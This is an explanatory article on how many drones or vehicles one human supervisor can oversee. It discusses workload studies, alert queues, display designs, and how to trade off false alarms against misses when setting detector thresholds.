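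Two research programmes seem to disagree especially sharply. In one, at NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia, researchers flew five drones at once, with each supervisor monitoring only one. They then simulated the supervision of several aircraft and asked operators for feedback. When shown static mock-ups of a ten-vehicle screen, the operators worried about the amount of information and expected their attention to suffer. The researchers concluded that going from four vehicles to ten would fundamentally change the task and probably require a new interface.

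Aerospace America quotes a consultant, Virginia Stouffer, who heard the presentation and took it to mean that more than four aircraft would be problematic. The tests don't establish this, because a static picture can't show whether people would cope with ten moving aircraft, and the operators were giving opinions about a screen that the researchers had designed for fewer. Michael Politowicz, one of the NASA researchers, told the magazine that the answer depends on what the operator has to do, and that results for one type of operation don't necessarily apply to another.

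The other programme is a collaboration between Oregon State University and Wing. Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, had six Wing pilots supervise simulated deliveries around Dallas and Fort Worth. Each pilot did two one-hour sessions, one with an average of about 30 drones in the air and one with about 76. (An unexplained setting made the busier session's average vary between test weeks, from 62 drones to 90.) In both sessions, the pilots had to deal with one nearby crewed aircraft, then two, and finally bad weather.

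The researchers used sensors to estimate workload from signals such as heart rate, breathing, eye movements and muscle activity. On their scale from 0 to 100, a score of 60 or more means overload. The average was about 29 whether the pilots had 30 drones or 76. The pilots' own ratings were slightly lower in the busier session, and they clicked and scrolled less.

The team's own computer model had got this badly wrong. The modelling software normally adds the same amount of workload for every extra drone. The researchers thought this unrealistic for highly automated drones, so they used a formula in which each extra drone adds less than the one before:

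*Workload = a × (1 + r × ln n)*

Here *a* is the workload of supervising one drone, *n* is the number of drones, *ln* is the natural logarithm, and *r* sets how quickly workload grows. They set *r* to 0.5, based partly on *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (Adams, Uriarte and colleagues, 2022), a report on a project for ASSURE, the US aviation regulator's university research centre. Increasing the number of drones from 29 to 76 raises the calculated workload by 18%. The full model predicted the same percentage increase, from 78 to 92. Those scores would have meant overload in both sessions, but the pilots were nowhere near overloaded.

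A later paper from the group, *Workload Modeling for 1:N UAS Delivery Operations* (Mallampati, Bhagat Smith and colleagues, 2025), also modelled a pilot supervising a large delivery fleet. According to its abstract, the number of aircraft had a small effect on workload, and other visual and mental demands of the task seemed to account for the changes in workload.

Adams and colleagues tested six people, too few to support their claim that the results "debunk the traditional theory" that more drones harm a pilot's performance. All six did the busier session second, when they already knew what to expect, and several said that not knowing had made the first session feel harder. Practice could therefore have hidden some effect of the extra drones. Wing also has a commercial interest in large fleets and supplied the simulator, the interface and the pilots, although the funding came through a NASA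 award.

The weather test shows that a supervisor with a low workload can still miss an important change. Bad weather was the one event that required the pilots to act, by pausing deliveries. In the session with fewer drones, four of the six pilots gave a wrong answer about the state of the operation more than two minutes after the weather report changed, apparently because they had not reacted to it. Three were still wrong more than five minutes after the change. Their workload scores stayed in the normal range. The researchers blamed the briefings before the session, and the pilots were also reading a plain text slide instead of their usual weather tools.

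Much of the conflict between the two programmes comes from differences in what people had to do. The Langley operators were thinking about monitoring ten individual aircraft. The pilots in the Wing simulation could essentially only let deliveries continue or pause them, and they spent most of their time looking at a map of crewed aircraft. An approaching helicopter or a weather report needs about the same attention whether there are 30 drones in the area or 76.

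The planned events also stayed much the same as the number of drones rose, and none was a fault in an individual drone. The experiment therefore tested whether more drones are harder to oversee when they add no extra problems. But alert floods are likely when each added vehicle raises its own alerts, and the experiment did not test that situation. If each of those 76 drones had raised one alert an hour, and each alert had taken 90 seconds to clear, the pilots would have received nearly twice as many alerts as they could handle.

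The results for four, nine and 76 vehicles can therefore all be right, because the vehicles had very different neglect times in the fan-out formula. Going from four to nine robots overwhelmed people in Dahiya and colleagues' study because the robots needed help constantly. Wing's drones needed almost no individual help, so going from 30 to 76 made little difference.

Passenger aircraft are at the other end of the scale from delivery drones. The air-taxi company Wisk is aiming for one supervisor for every three aircraft. Aerospace Testing International reports that it completed a simulation of this with NASA in controlled airspace, with the aircraft flying alongside conventional traffic. The air traffic controllers used their existing procedures, so each aircraft presumably added its own exchanges with them. According to AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous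 Aircraft*, the tests measured communication response times, task delays, situation awareness and workload. The delays are particularly useful because they can be compared with the waits that a queue calculation predicts.

### Rules on vehicles per supervisor

US aviation rules limit how many drones one pilot can fly, but the limit depends on the operator's permission. Section 107.35 of the federal aviation regulations, which covers small drones, allows a pilot to operate only one at a time unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants a waiver. Package-delivery companies can get a different certificate, and by November 2024 five of them had one that let each pilot fly several drones beyond the pilot's sight in limited areas. The Las Vegas police pilot's limit of four drones also comes from permission for a particular operation.

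In August 2025 the FAA proposed a general rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight, which would reduce the need for case-by-case permission. Anyone planning a fleet should check the rule's current text and the conditions of their own approval before deciding how many supervisors to hire.

An operator who applies for a waiver must show that the operation can be safe, but there is no generally accepted workload test. Adams and colleagues hoped data like theirs would inform the FAA and help develop a standard for evaluating such systems. A NASA working group is still trying to determine the minimum number of people who can safely oversee a given number of aircraft, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA Ames meeting to shape framework for routine autonomous multi-aircraft operations*.

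Robotaxi companies have more freedom because no US federal rule caps the number of cars per remote assistant. States have their own rules for driverless cars, and Senator Markey has called for federal oversight. Waymo's own staffing decisions result in an average of about 43 cars for each agent on duty.

A fixed ratio of vehicles to supervisors would be easy to enforce but would not prevent alert floods. The original invented fleet and the version with the worse detector both have one supervisor for 50 drones. The supervisor of the original fleet is free most of the time, but with the worse detector, alerts arrive faster than the 40 an hour the supervisor can clear. A limit on how long alerts may wait would distinguish between these two fleets, but a regulator could enforce it only if companies recorded and reported their waiting times.

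## Why busy supervisors turn reactive, and displays that show trouble earlier

A supervisor can answer every alert promptly and still lose track of the fleet, because answering alerts leaves less time to look at the vehicles that haven't raised any. The next problem is probably developing on one of those vehicles.

### How alerts crowd out looking ahead

Supervisors become reactive because each alert takes them away from scanning the rest of the fleet. A vehicle that has begun to drift from normal then goes unnoticed until a reading crosses the detector's limit. The supervisor starts working out what is wrong only at that point, with less time left to fix it. Meanwhile, alerts from other vehicles interrupt and prolong the diagnosis, which leaves even less time for scanning.

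The invented fleet gives a sense of scale. Each of its drones raises 0.139 alerts an hour, and the supervisor takes 90 seconds to deal with each alert, so every drone uses up about 12.5 seconds of the supervisor's hour. If the supervisor has no other duties and spends the rest of the hour looking over the fleet, the time left for each drone is:

*Seconds per drone per hour = 3,600 ÷ number of drones − 12.5*

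That comes to about 60 seconds per drone with 50 drones and about 2 seconds with 250. Much of the drop comes from sharing one hour among more drones, since 250 drones would get only 14.4 seconds each even without alerts. Alerts take up all but about 2 of those seconds.

To see how this affects the chance of spotting trouble early, suppose that a useful look at one drone takes three seconds and that a certain fault is visible on the screen for ten minutes before it triggers an alert. These two assumptions are also invented.

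| Drones in the invented fleet | Time left per drone per hour | Time to look over the whole fleet once | Chance of looking at the faulty drone before its alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 seconds | 3 minutes | Certain |
| 100 | 23 seconds | 8 minutes | Certain |
| 200 | 5 seconds | 33 minutes | 30% |
| 250 | 2 seconds | 95 minutes | 11% |

The figures in the last column are optimistic because they are based on the supervisor checking the drones at an even pace. With 250 drones, the queue calculation gives busy spells of about 11 minutes on average, with breaks of less than two minutes between them. The supervisor may also look at a drone and miss the fault because of change blindness.

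Late diagnosis makes this worse. If it added ten seconds to each alert, the time left for each of 250 drones would fall from about 2 seconds an hour to half a second.

Supervisors may also stop looking ahead because they expect an alert, even when they have time to look. *Assessing the Impact of Haptic Peripheral Displays for UAV Operators* (Donmez, Graham and Cummings, 2008) describes an earlier experiment in which military personnel supervised no more than four simulated drones with the help of warning sounds. Most participants said they relied mainly on the sounds and did not look for a drone straying off course until they heard a warning.

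### Two ways of monitoring

Smallman and Cook drew reactive and proactive monitoring as two flow charts. The reactive chart shows how the operators they interviewed worked, both in industry and with military vehicles. An alarm comes in, and the operator diagnoses the problem and acts. Nobody has chosen beforehand what to watch, so deviations can go undetected or be noticed late. The operator must then diagnose them under time pressure, often while further uninformative alarms arrive. A plant run this way can stay in a permanent state of alarm and never reach its best operating conditions.

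The proactive chart starts before anything has gone wrong, when the supervisor chooses a monitoring strategy by deciding what to check and which indicators would reveal it. This is much like testing a hypothesis such as "the process is stable". Smallman and Cook built the rest of the chart on three phases from a 2006 paper by Burns on the petrochemical industry: detect a deviation, predict the problem it will lead to, and compensate for it.

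Suppose a drone in the invented fleet has 40% of its charge left and should need 30% to fly home, but a headwind makes it use power a quarter faster than planned.

- A supervisor who has chosen to check whether every drone can get home sees the unusual power use early (the deviation). At this rate the drone will need 37.5% and land with only 2.5% left (the prediction). The supervisor sends it to a closer landing site (the compensation).
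- A supervisor who waits for an alert, from a detector with a fixed limit of 15% charge, hears nothing until the drone is two-thirds of the way home. By then it has 15% left and needs 12.5%, and the closer landing site may be behind it.

Smallman and Cook list only one disadvantage of proactive monitoring, which is that it depends on choosing the right indicators. Watching a few well-chosen indicators makes the work faster, but watching the wrong ones can delay detection. A supervisor who is checking battery charge, for example, will not see that a parcel is working loose. Even with proactive monitoring, a fleet therefore still needs a detector that raises alerts on the indicators nobody is watching.

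The proactive chart also looks better because it shows an ideal, while the reactive chart shows everyday practice. The reactive chart came from people working with poor tools, and the proactive one combined experts' wishes with earlier research and military doctrine. The experts already knew that looking ahead was better and did it when they could, despite their displays. This doesn't mean they would do it most of the time with better displays.

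### One altitude alert with two causes

The Reaper's altitude alert shows why diagnosis takes so long. The pilot gets the same alert whether the aircraft is in the mode that puts speed first, in which case it will recover by itself, or its speed lever is less than fully forward, in which case it will not.

While searching other screens for the cause of an alert, the pilot does not know whether it is urgent. If a second alert arrives, the pilot has to choose between them without knowing what either means. One person with one aircraft can probably tolerate this, but a supervisor with dozens would have to search repeatedly, mostly for aircraft that need no action.

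Cook and Smallman noted that the system already held information of this kind. Here it held the flight mode and the lever setting, so software could combine them with the altitude and report whether the aircraft will recover by itself. Showing the altitude trend would help less, because an aircraft in speed mode could still be moving away from its altitude when the alert comes, and would then look like one that was never going to recover.

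Suppressing the alert whenever speed mode is on would save more time, but it would also hide an aircraft that fails to recover while in that mode.

Faster diagnosis would also leave more time for looking ahead. If clearer alerts cut handling time in the invented fleet from 90 seconds to 45, the supervisor of 250 drones would have about 8 seconds an hour for each drone, four times as much as before.

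### Symbols for trends and a board for missions

Smallman and Cook blame much of the reactive habit on displays that imitate the physical world. The standard screen in a process plant overlays live readings on the engineers' diagram of pipes and instruments. An operator can see that a temperature is 81 degrees, but has to remember that it was 78 ten minutes ago and work out whether the rise matters.

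Smallman and Cook call the preference for such displays naive realism, because people like realistic pictures and overestimate how much they can get from them. In earlier experiments from the same research programme, both beginners and experts preferred realistic three-dimensional icons of aircraft and ships, but identified them more slowly and less accurately than plainer symbols. People who had to report important changes in naval airspace after an interruption did badly with a real-time display and even worse with an instant replay. They did far better when software picked out the changes, although they underestimated how useful this was. Designers may therefore choose the wrong display if they rely on supervisors' preferences.

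For process plants, Smallman and Cook designed the Trendicon, a small symbol that replaces a live number and shows what an operator would otherwise have to work out from it. In their example, a black bar like a thermometer shows that a reading is above normal, a triangle shows that it is rising, and a bold outline shows that it is getting worse. The grey fill means the reading has not reached its alarm limit. Once it does, the fill turns yellow or red. An operator can compare many of these symbols at a glance and open any of them to see the full graph. The aim is for the operator to notice that a reading is getting worse before it reaches its alarm limit.

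Their design for military supervisors, the Contextualized Trend Board, applies the same idea to whole missions. Each row shows one mission's schedule, risk and importance, a few indicators of how well it is going, the circumstances that affect it, and the actions available. Software combines readings from vehicles and sensors into the mission indicators and projects how they will change. In the sample screen, a communications mission has a large red bar for risk. Its resilience is getting worse, and a red mark beside its symbol shows that the software projects it will become critical. Another column shows that weather has affected the figure, so the supervisor can see a likely cause without opening anything else.

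The board would suit a supervisor who has 2 seconds an hour for each vehicle, because 250 drones might be flying only a handful of missions. But combining readings can hide trouble. If 49 of 50 drones will deliver on time, a punctuality indicator reads 98% and looks normal, even if the fiftieth has a failing battery. Mission indicators work only if they still reveal a serious fault in a single vehicle.

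Projection can also cause false alarms. If a reading keeps rising by one degree a minute, it will cross a limit ten degrees away in ten minutes, so a projected alert could come ten minutes earlier than an ordinary one. But many readings rise for a few minutes and then level off, and each of those could trigger a needless alert.

Smallman and Cook, who had applied for a patent on the Trendicon, described both designs as prototypes and did not measure whether they helped people find problems sooner. The evidence for the designs therefore comes from the earlier experiments with other displays and from later tests of similar ideas.

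### Tests of earlier warnings

Two of the most relevant tests used sound and touch. Both compared an ordinary alert, which comes once a drone has strayed a certain distance, with a signal that changes continuously as the drone strays further.

In the sound experiment, Graham and Cummings (2007) analysed results from 39 military participants. Each supervised one drone in one session and four in another, while listening for a code word in radio chatter. Some heard a single beep when a drone left its course. Others heard a continuous sound that changed as the drone strayed further, and they corrected the course significantly faster. One participant with the beep reported seeing the drone drift but waiting for the beep to confirm it, and others may have done the same.

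The continuous sound apparently drowned out a second warning, a beep of about 18 milliseconds that signaled a drone would be late to a target. Participants who had both sounds were the slowest to deal with late drones. The problem went away when the lateness warning kept playing until the participant responded. Many participants, including Air Force pilots, also said they would not want to listen to continuous noise for hours, day after day.

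Donmez and colleagues then tested touch-based alerts in a pilot study with four simulated drones. A wristband either gave a continuous signal, buzzing more often and more strongly as a drone strayed further off course, or buzzed once when the drone was ten degrees off. A vest inflated when a drone was going to be late, and either stayed inflated until the participant acted or deflated after two seconds. The 12 people in the analysis corrected course deviations about 2.5 seconds faster with the continuous wristband signal, but responded to late drones about 1.7 seconds faster with the brief vest signal.

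Donmez and colleagues concluded that continuous signals suit things that change gradually, such as a drone's distance from its course, and that ordinary alerts suit events that either happen or don't. This is plausible, but most of the participants belonged to the laboratory that ran the study, and the study used a different device for each kind of problem. Most participants preferred the single buzz even though they were slower with it, which fits Smallman and Cook's findings about preferences. Several suggested a wristband that stays still until a drone passes a limit and then buzzes harder the further it strays. That would stop the constant buzzing, but the supervisor would again get no warning until a drone crossed the limit.

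A gain of two or three seconds is small when alerts wait several minutes. A continuous signal also seems unlikely to work for a large fleet, because with 250 drones at least one would nearly always be a little off course and the buzzing would hardly ever stop.

Other researchers have put predictions on the screen. One approach, ecological interface design, builds a display around the physical limits of the work so that the user can see what is still possible. *An Ecological Approach to the Supervisory Control of UAV Swarms*, by Fuchs, Borst and colleagues, describes a display that shows how far each of four surveillance drones can still fly and how much ground the group will cover. Ten participants were able to control the drones with it and deal with problems during the mission. This is encouraging evidence that the display is usable, but four is a small number of drones to manage. *Ecological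 Interface for Collaboration of Multiple UAVs in Remote Areas* (2016) found that a display of this type could handle more drones up to a point, after which some of its graphics caused clutter. It proposed grouping information and showing some of it only on request.

*FleetScape* (2026) tested a three-dimensional tabletop map of a drone fleet in mixed reality. The researchers ran simulations with 5, 10 and 15 drones, pausing at several points to ask pilots about the mission.

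| Average score on questions about the mission | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is happening | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| What it means | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| What will happen next | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.72 |

With more drones, the pilots got better at reporting what was happening but worse at understanding it, which is roughly what one would expect of people who keep up with events but have no time to think about them. Their scores for predicting what would happen next fit this explanation less well, because they fell and then partly recovered. Scores also varied a lot between pilots, and the simulated GPS failures changed with the size of the fleet, so the number of drones was not the only difference. The pilots used the fleet status board mainly to respond to alerts. Supervisors can evidently use a status display reactively even if it shows every drone all the time.

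Software can also predict problems and alert the supervisor before they happen. Al-Hussaini, Gregory and Gupta, in *An Alert-Generation Framework for Human-Supervised, Multi-Agent Teams*, designed such a system for robots on disaster-relief missions, where people may not hear from a robot for a long time. The system turns each robot's instructions into a model of what it will do next and simulates the mission many times. If something unwanted, such as two robots failing to meet as planned, happens in a larger share of the simulations than a limit the supervisor has chosen, the system raises an alert.

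Rare failures are a difficulty for this method. If a robot has a 1 in 200 chance of breaking down, a hundred ordinary simulations will more likely than not contain no breakdown at all. The system therefore deliberately simulates breakdowns and weights the results by how likely they are:

*Contribution of one failure = probability of the failure × probability of the unwanted event if it occurs*

The system can make some predictions without simulation. For example, a robot is certain to miss a meeting if it could not reach the meeting point in time even in a straight line at top speed.

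In one simulated mission, the estimated probability of a missed meeting after news that another robot had broken down ranged from 0 to 41%, depending on where and when the breakdown happened. A person could hardly calculate this during an operation. But even if the 41% is exactly right, an alert at that level will be unnecessary 59% of the time. Al-Hussaini and colleagues tested the software without human supervisors, so their results cannot show whether people would benefit from the earlier warning or just get more alerts.

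### Catching up after an interruption

A supervisor who has been busy with an alert needs to find out what has changed elsewhere. Van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen (2018) tested an aid for this in *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems*. They used a simulation of dynamic positioning, in which a computer uses thrusters to hold a ship or floating platform in place. Experienced operators were hard to recruit, so the researchers trained 22 students for the task.

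Each student watched nine readings, such as wind strength and thruster power, in 12 scenarios of about five minutes. In half the scenarios, the student had to leave the readings for about two minutes to do an unrelated task. In half of the 12, the software put a lasting arrow beside any reading that had risen or fallen by more than a set amount within five seconds. Each scenario ended with an alarm, and the student had to choose one of six responses, from "OK" to detaching the vessel.

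| Condition | Correct responses | Workload rating (0 to 150) |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupted, without arrows | 58% | 78.6 |
| Interrupted, with arrows | 78% | 67.3 |
| Not interrupted, without arrows | 80% | 49.6 |
| Not interrupted, with arrows | 70% | 52.7 |

After an interruption, the arrows brought the share of correct responses back to about the level seen without an interruption, and lowered the workload. But the students still took about 24 seconds to respond correctly, compared with 26 without the arrows and 15 with no interruption. Van der Kleij and colleagues suggest that the arrows showed what had changed but did not help the students remember what they had been doing. An aid for fleet supervisors might therefore also need to show their last action on a vehicle and what they had left unfinished.

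Without an interruption, the arrows did not help and may have done some harm. The drop in correct responses could easily have been due to chance. Van der Kleij and colleagues concluded that the arrows raised workload in this condition, but the difference was only 3 points on a 150-point scale, and they did not report a separate test of it. They did establish that the arrows' effect on workload depended on whether there had been an interruption. The students complained that the arrows distracted them and gave them more to attend to, which is consistent with a higher workload.

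Supervisors of large fleets are nearly always in the interrupted condition. Even when they aren't handling an alert, they can look closely at only one or two drones at a time, so they return to each of the others after a gap. Change markers are therefore likely to be more useful for a fleet than they were for one ship with nine readings. But 250 drones would produce many more arrows, most of them for changes that don't matter. Showing a vehicle's changes when the supervisor turns to it would probably work better than marking every change on every vehicle all the time.

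Van der Kleij and colleagues proposed something similar, an aid that switches on only when the person needs it, perhaps by tracking their eye movements. *Eyes on the Mission* (2026) tested eye tracking with people commanding simulated drone missions, using it to guide their attention with on-screen cues. Their performance improved, and 88% reported not noticing the cues. None reported being annoyed, unlike participants in several earlier studies of more conspicuous cues. The researchers don't know exactly why such subtle cues worked, and they call for more studies of whether people can benefit from information they don't consciously notice.

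### Long quiet shifts

A supervisor who gets few alerts has time to look ahead but may not use it to watch the fleet. In a 2010 study by Hart, also at MIT, people supervised several simulated vehicles during a long, quiet shift. On average, they gave the screen their full attention for only 34% of the time and were completely distracted for about 44%.

Distraction did not always hurt performance. The second-best participant was distracted about 45% of the time but kept switching attention back to the task, and did about as well as the best, who was distracted 10% of the time. This gave Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues the idea of prompting people to switch back, which they tested in *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*. Nine students each supervised four simulated vehicles in two four-hour sessions, and were free to read, eat, chat and use their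 laptops. In one session, doorbell-like chimes played at varying intervals to remind them to look at the screen.

The chimes had no significant effect on attention, workload or scores. The students were unusually attentive, so there was little for a reminder to improve. They were fully attentive 64% of the time and distracted only 12% of the time. Each had been promised $400, with a $250 gift card for the best score, and most scored low on a test of how easily they get bored. Full attention fell to 58% in the second session, when they knew the task better. Employees who do the same job every day might be even less attentive.

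One student was distracted for 31% of the session with chimes, and his attention rose and fell with them. He scored above the group's average in that session and below it in the session without chimes, which Mkrtchyan and colleagues took as a sign that prompts can help people who are easily distracted. However, his own score was lower with the chimes. He did that session first, so lack of practice could explain the lower score, but one person's results aren't enough to tell.

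The task required the students to be active for only 2.1% of the time, but they were active for 14.6%, mostly because they chose to do more than they had to. The supervisor of the original invented fleet of 50 drones spends not much more, about 17% of working time, on alerts. The calculation earlier in this section assumed that such a supervisor spends every free minute looking over the drones. Judging by Hart's participants, many people would not, so 60 seconds per drone is the most a supervisor could give, and some would give far less.

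Some students said the chimes confused them because they were already watching the screen and didn't know why they were being told to. A chime gives no reason to look at one vehicle more than another. A prompt with a specific question, such as whether every drone can get home on its remaining charge, would give the supervisor something to look for. Mkrtchyan and colleagues did not test such prompts, and each one would be another message to deal with.

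## Setting the threshold: false alarms, misses and how people respond

An anomaly detector needs a threshold, the point at which a reading is abnormal enough to raise an alert. Setting it too low can flood the supervisor with false alarms, while setting it too high means the supervisor never hears about some real problems.

### What moving the threshold does

Suppose healthy drone motors run at 40 to 70 degrees and failing ones at 60 to 90. A motor at 65 degrees could be either. With the threshold at 60, the detector catches every failing motor but also flags healthy ones that run warm. Raising the threshold to 70 eliminates the false alarms, but the detector then misses failing motors that are still below 70. Any threshold in between produces some errors of each kind.

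Signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from background noise, describes a general trade-off between false alarms and misses. Moving the threshold reduces one but increases the other. Reducing both requires a detector that separates healthy vehicles from failing ones more clearly.

A better detector usually needs more information. If healthy motors pass 60 degrees only on hot days, a detector that also measures air temperature can allow for the heat. When a supplier claims to have halved the false alarms, a designer should ask whether misses increased. If they did, the supplier may only have moved the threshold.

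Designers have generally chosen low thresholds, which produce many more false alarms than misses, according to *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005). This is understandable, since a false alarm wastes a minute or two and a miss can lead to the loss of an aircraft.

### Finding the best threshold

The best threshold depends on how common real problems are and on the costs and payoffs of the detector's wrong and right answers, as Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) point out in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. If correct answers cost nothing, the standard rule is:

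*β = ((1 − p) ÷ p) × (F ÷ M)*

- *β* (beta) is the threshold, expressed as a ratio. The detector should raise an alert when a reading is at least β times as likely to come from a vehicle with a real problem as from a normal one.
- *p* is the base rate, here the probability that a given check coincides with a real problem.
- *F* is the cost of a false alarm.
- *M* is the cost of a miss, meaning the extra harm compared with catching the problem.

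The threshold should be higher when problems are rare and lower when misses are much worse than false alarms. The original invented fleet has one real problem and 60,000 checks an hour, so if each problem shows up in a single check, *p* is about 1 in 60,000. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, β is about 60,000 ÷ 100, or 600.

A reading exactly at that threshold has only about a 1% chance of indicating a real problem. It is still worth an alert because one miss is as bad as 100 false alarms. A large share of false alarms therefore doesn't prove that the threshold is wrong.

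Designers rarely know β for a detector they have bought, but they can compare its settings directly. Suppose the invented fleet's detector has a stricter setting that cuts the false-alarm probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 but catches only 80% of real problems.

| Setting in the invented fleet of 50 drones | False alarms per hour | True alerts per hour | Share that are real | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
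| Original | 6 | 0.95 | 14% | One every 20 hours |
| Stricter | 0.6 | 0.8 | 57% | One every 5 hours |

The stricter setting produces 5.4 fewer false alarms an hour but 0.15 more misses, or 36 fewer false alarms for each extra miss. It is the better choice only if a miss does less harm than 36 false alarms, which take up 54 minutes of the supervisor's time at 90 seconds each. Few companies would risk a drone to save an hour's work, so the original setting looks better here, even though most of its alerts are false.

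The harm a miss can do varies widely between vehicles and faults. A robotaxi with a failed sensor may be able to stop safely on its own, though it might block traffic. A drone with a failing motor may have nowhere to land. A miss also matters less if something else, such as another indicator or a request for help from the vehicle, will soon reveal the problem.

Many misses are only delays. A battery that is failing at 10:00 will probably be worse at 10:05, and a strict detector may flag it then. The stricter setting delays the warning by five minutes, which may matter little for a slow leak but a great deal for a drone far from a landing site. It therefore makes sense to set a separate threshold for each indicator, perhaps a low one for battery problems and a high one for late parcels.

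### Why false alarms cost more when the supervisor is busy

The rule treats the cost of a false alarm as fixed, but it rises with utilisation. A false alarm takes up the supervisor's time and also holds up the alerts behind it. If alerts arrive and get handled as in the earlier queue calculation, one extra false alarm adds this much to the waits of all other alerts combined:

*Added waiting = average handling time × utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation)²*

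In the invented fleet, with its original detector setting and 90 seconds per alert, that comes to 23 seconds with 50 drones, 11 minutes with 200 and 76 minutes with 250. The effect of one false alarm is about 200 times as large with 250 drones as with 50.

This can reverse the choice of threshold. Suppose an alert is useful only if the supervisor turns to it within five minutes. The table gives the share of real problems that the detector catches and the supervisor reaches in time.

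| Drones in the invented fleet | Original setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 94% | 80% |
| 100 | 91% | 80% |
| 200 | 71% | 79% |
| 250 | 42% | 79% |

Above about 175 drones, the stricter setting works better. With 250 drones, the original setting catches 95% of problems, but the supervisor responds to fewer than half of them within five minutes.

The exact crossover depends on the assumptions. It would come later if supervisors dismissed false alarms faster than they handled real ones, or if they could recognise urgent alerts and take them first. The general result depends less on these assumptions, because any queue gets longer when a busy person receives more work. A company that gives each supervisor more vehicles without changing the threshold may therefore end up with the wrong one, even if the detector and the vehicles perform as before.

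### Compliance and reliance

These calculations also assume that the supervisor treats every alert alike, whatever the detector's record. But people adjust to a detector's errors by changing their compliance, which is how readily they act when an alert sounds, and their reliance, which is how far they trust silence to mean that all is well. Meyer (2001, 2004) drew this distinction.

Ideally, compliance would depend on the share of alerts that are real, and reliance would depend on how often silence is correct. With the stricter setting, the invented fleet's supervisor should respond to alerts more readily, because 57% are real instead of 14%. The supervisor should also trust silence a little less, because the system misses one event per 250 drone flight hours instead of one per 1,000.

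Dixon and Wickens tested whether people behave like this. Their pilots flew a simulated drone through a series of waypoints, searched for targets and watched four gauges for system failures. A detector sounded an alert when it classified a gauge reading as a failure. When the detector missed more failures, only reliance fell. More false alarms reduced compliance and appeared to reduce reliance too, but the experiment was too small to establish the effect on reliance.

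Wickens and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with eye tracking. They divided 39 student pilots into four groups. The first group had no detector, the second had a perfect one, the third had one that gave three false alarms and one miss, and the fourth had one that gave three misses and one false alarm. Each pilot faced ten failures, some during quiet flying and others while the pilot was inspecting a target.

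| | No detector | Perfect detector | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time spent looking at the gauges in quiet periods | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |
| Delay before first looking at the gauges, when busy | 19 seconds | 4.5 seconds | 16 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Failures caught when busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Time to report a failure when busy | 11 seconds | 5 seconds | 23 seconds | 15 seconds |

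Most of these results fit the theory. Pilots whose detector mostly missed failures watched the gauges more in quiet periods, but when an alert sounded they looked as promptly as those with a perfect detector. Pilots who got more false alarms took about four times as long to look, and then spent several more seconds checking whether the failure was real.

The false alarms also seemed to reduce reliance. That group looked at the gauges about as much as the pilots with no detector, although their detector caught nearly every failure. Wickens and colleagues suggested that false alarms might cause general distrust.

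In quiet periods, all four groups caught every failure, and any detector made them faster. The imperfect detectors did harm only when the pilots were busy. A company that tests a detector only in quiet periods could therefore wrongly conclude that its false alarms do not matter. The individual percentages are rough, though, because each group had only about ten pilots and each pilot faced only ten failures.

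### Whether false alarms also make people distrust silence

Dixon and colleagues designed a stronger test, in which each person encountered 32 errors of one kind after practice. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In each 30-second trial, they had to press a button if the gauge left its permitted range, which happened in half the trials.

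One group had no detector and another had a perfect one. Over 80 trials, the false-alarm group's detector caught all 40 failures but raised 32 false alarms. The miss group's detector raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Participants knew in advance which kind of error to expect.

Judging by their joystick control, the false-alarm group seems to have looked at the gauge even when the detector was silent, although they had no reason to because their detector never missed a failure. Before any alert sounded, their average tracking error was 243, compared with 98 in the group with no detector and 131 in the group with a perfect one. The miss group averaged 182, but the difference between the false-alarm and miss groups could have been due to chance.

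False alarms clearly harmed performance on the monitoring task itself. After a correct alert, the false-alarm group took 1.69 seconds to respond, compared with 0.37 seconds for the miss group. The false-alarm group agreed with 93% of correct alerts, so they were not ignoring the detector, but they apparently checked the gauge before responding. They still accepted about a third of the false alarms, and overall they were worse at telling failures from normal readings than people with no detector.

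Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms are more harmful than misses, and that compliance and reliance are not entirely independent. They suggested that because false alarms are noticeable and annoying, people may think of the detector as generally unreliable, while a miss can pass unnoticed. They also suggested that the sounds themselves may have disrupted the joystick task, since the false-alarm group heard 72 alerts and the miss group heard eight.

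Another possibility is that people looked at the gauge beforehand to prepare for the next alert. This would have made sense because an alert came in 90% of the false-alarm group's trials, always 5 to 12 seconds after the start. The researchers doubted this explanation because the group responded slowly. A drone supervisor usually can't predict when the next alert will come, so the loss of reliance may be smaller in a real fleet.

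About 56% of the alerts in the false-alarm group were real, almost the same share as in the invented fleet with the stricter setting, so supervisors might still double-check alerts even at that setting. Double-checking may be reasonable when nearly half the alerts are false, but it takes time, and designers should include that time when estimating the seconds per alert.

Other experiments complicate the claim that false alarms are worse than misses. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found that more false alerts lowered compliance but improved performance on the other task. They thought it was justified to accept four false alarms for each miss. Some later experiments have found that misses also reduce compliance, though less than they reduce reliance. Researchers broadly agree that false alarms slow the response to alerts and that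 misses make people watch more, but they disagree about the other effects of each.

The relative harm of false alarms and misses depends on what else the supervisor is doing. A detector that misses problems draws supervisors' attention away from any other demanding work they have. Slow responses matter more when answering alerts is their whole job.

### How accurate a detector must be to help

A detector can be so unreliable that people perform better without one. Wickens and Dixon reviewed earlier experiments and concluded that such automation was no longer useful below a reliability of about 70%. Busy pilots in the two experiments above caught fewer failures with the 60%-reliable detectors than with no detector.

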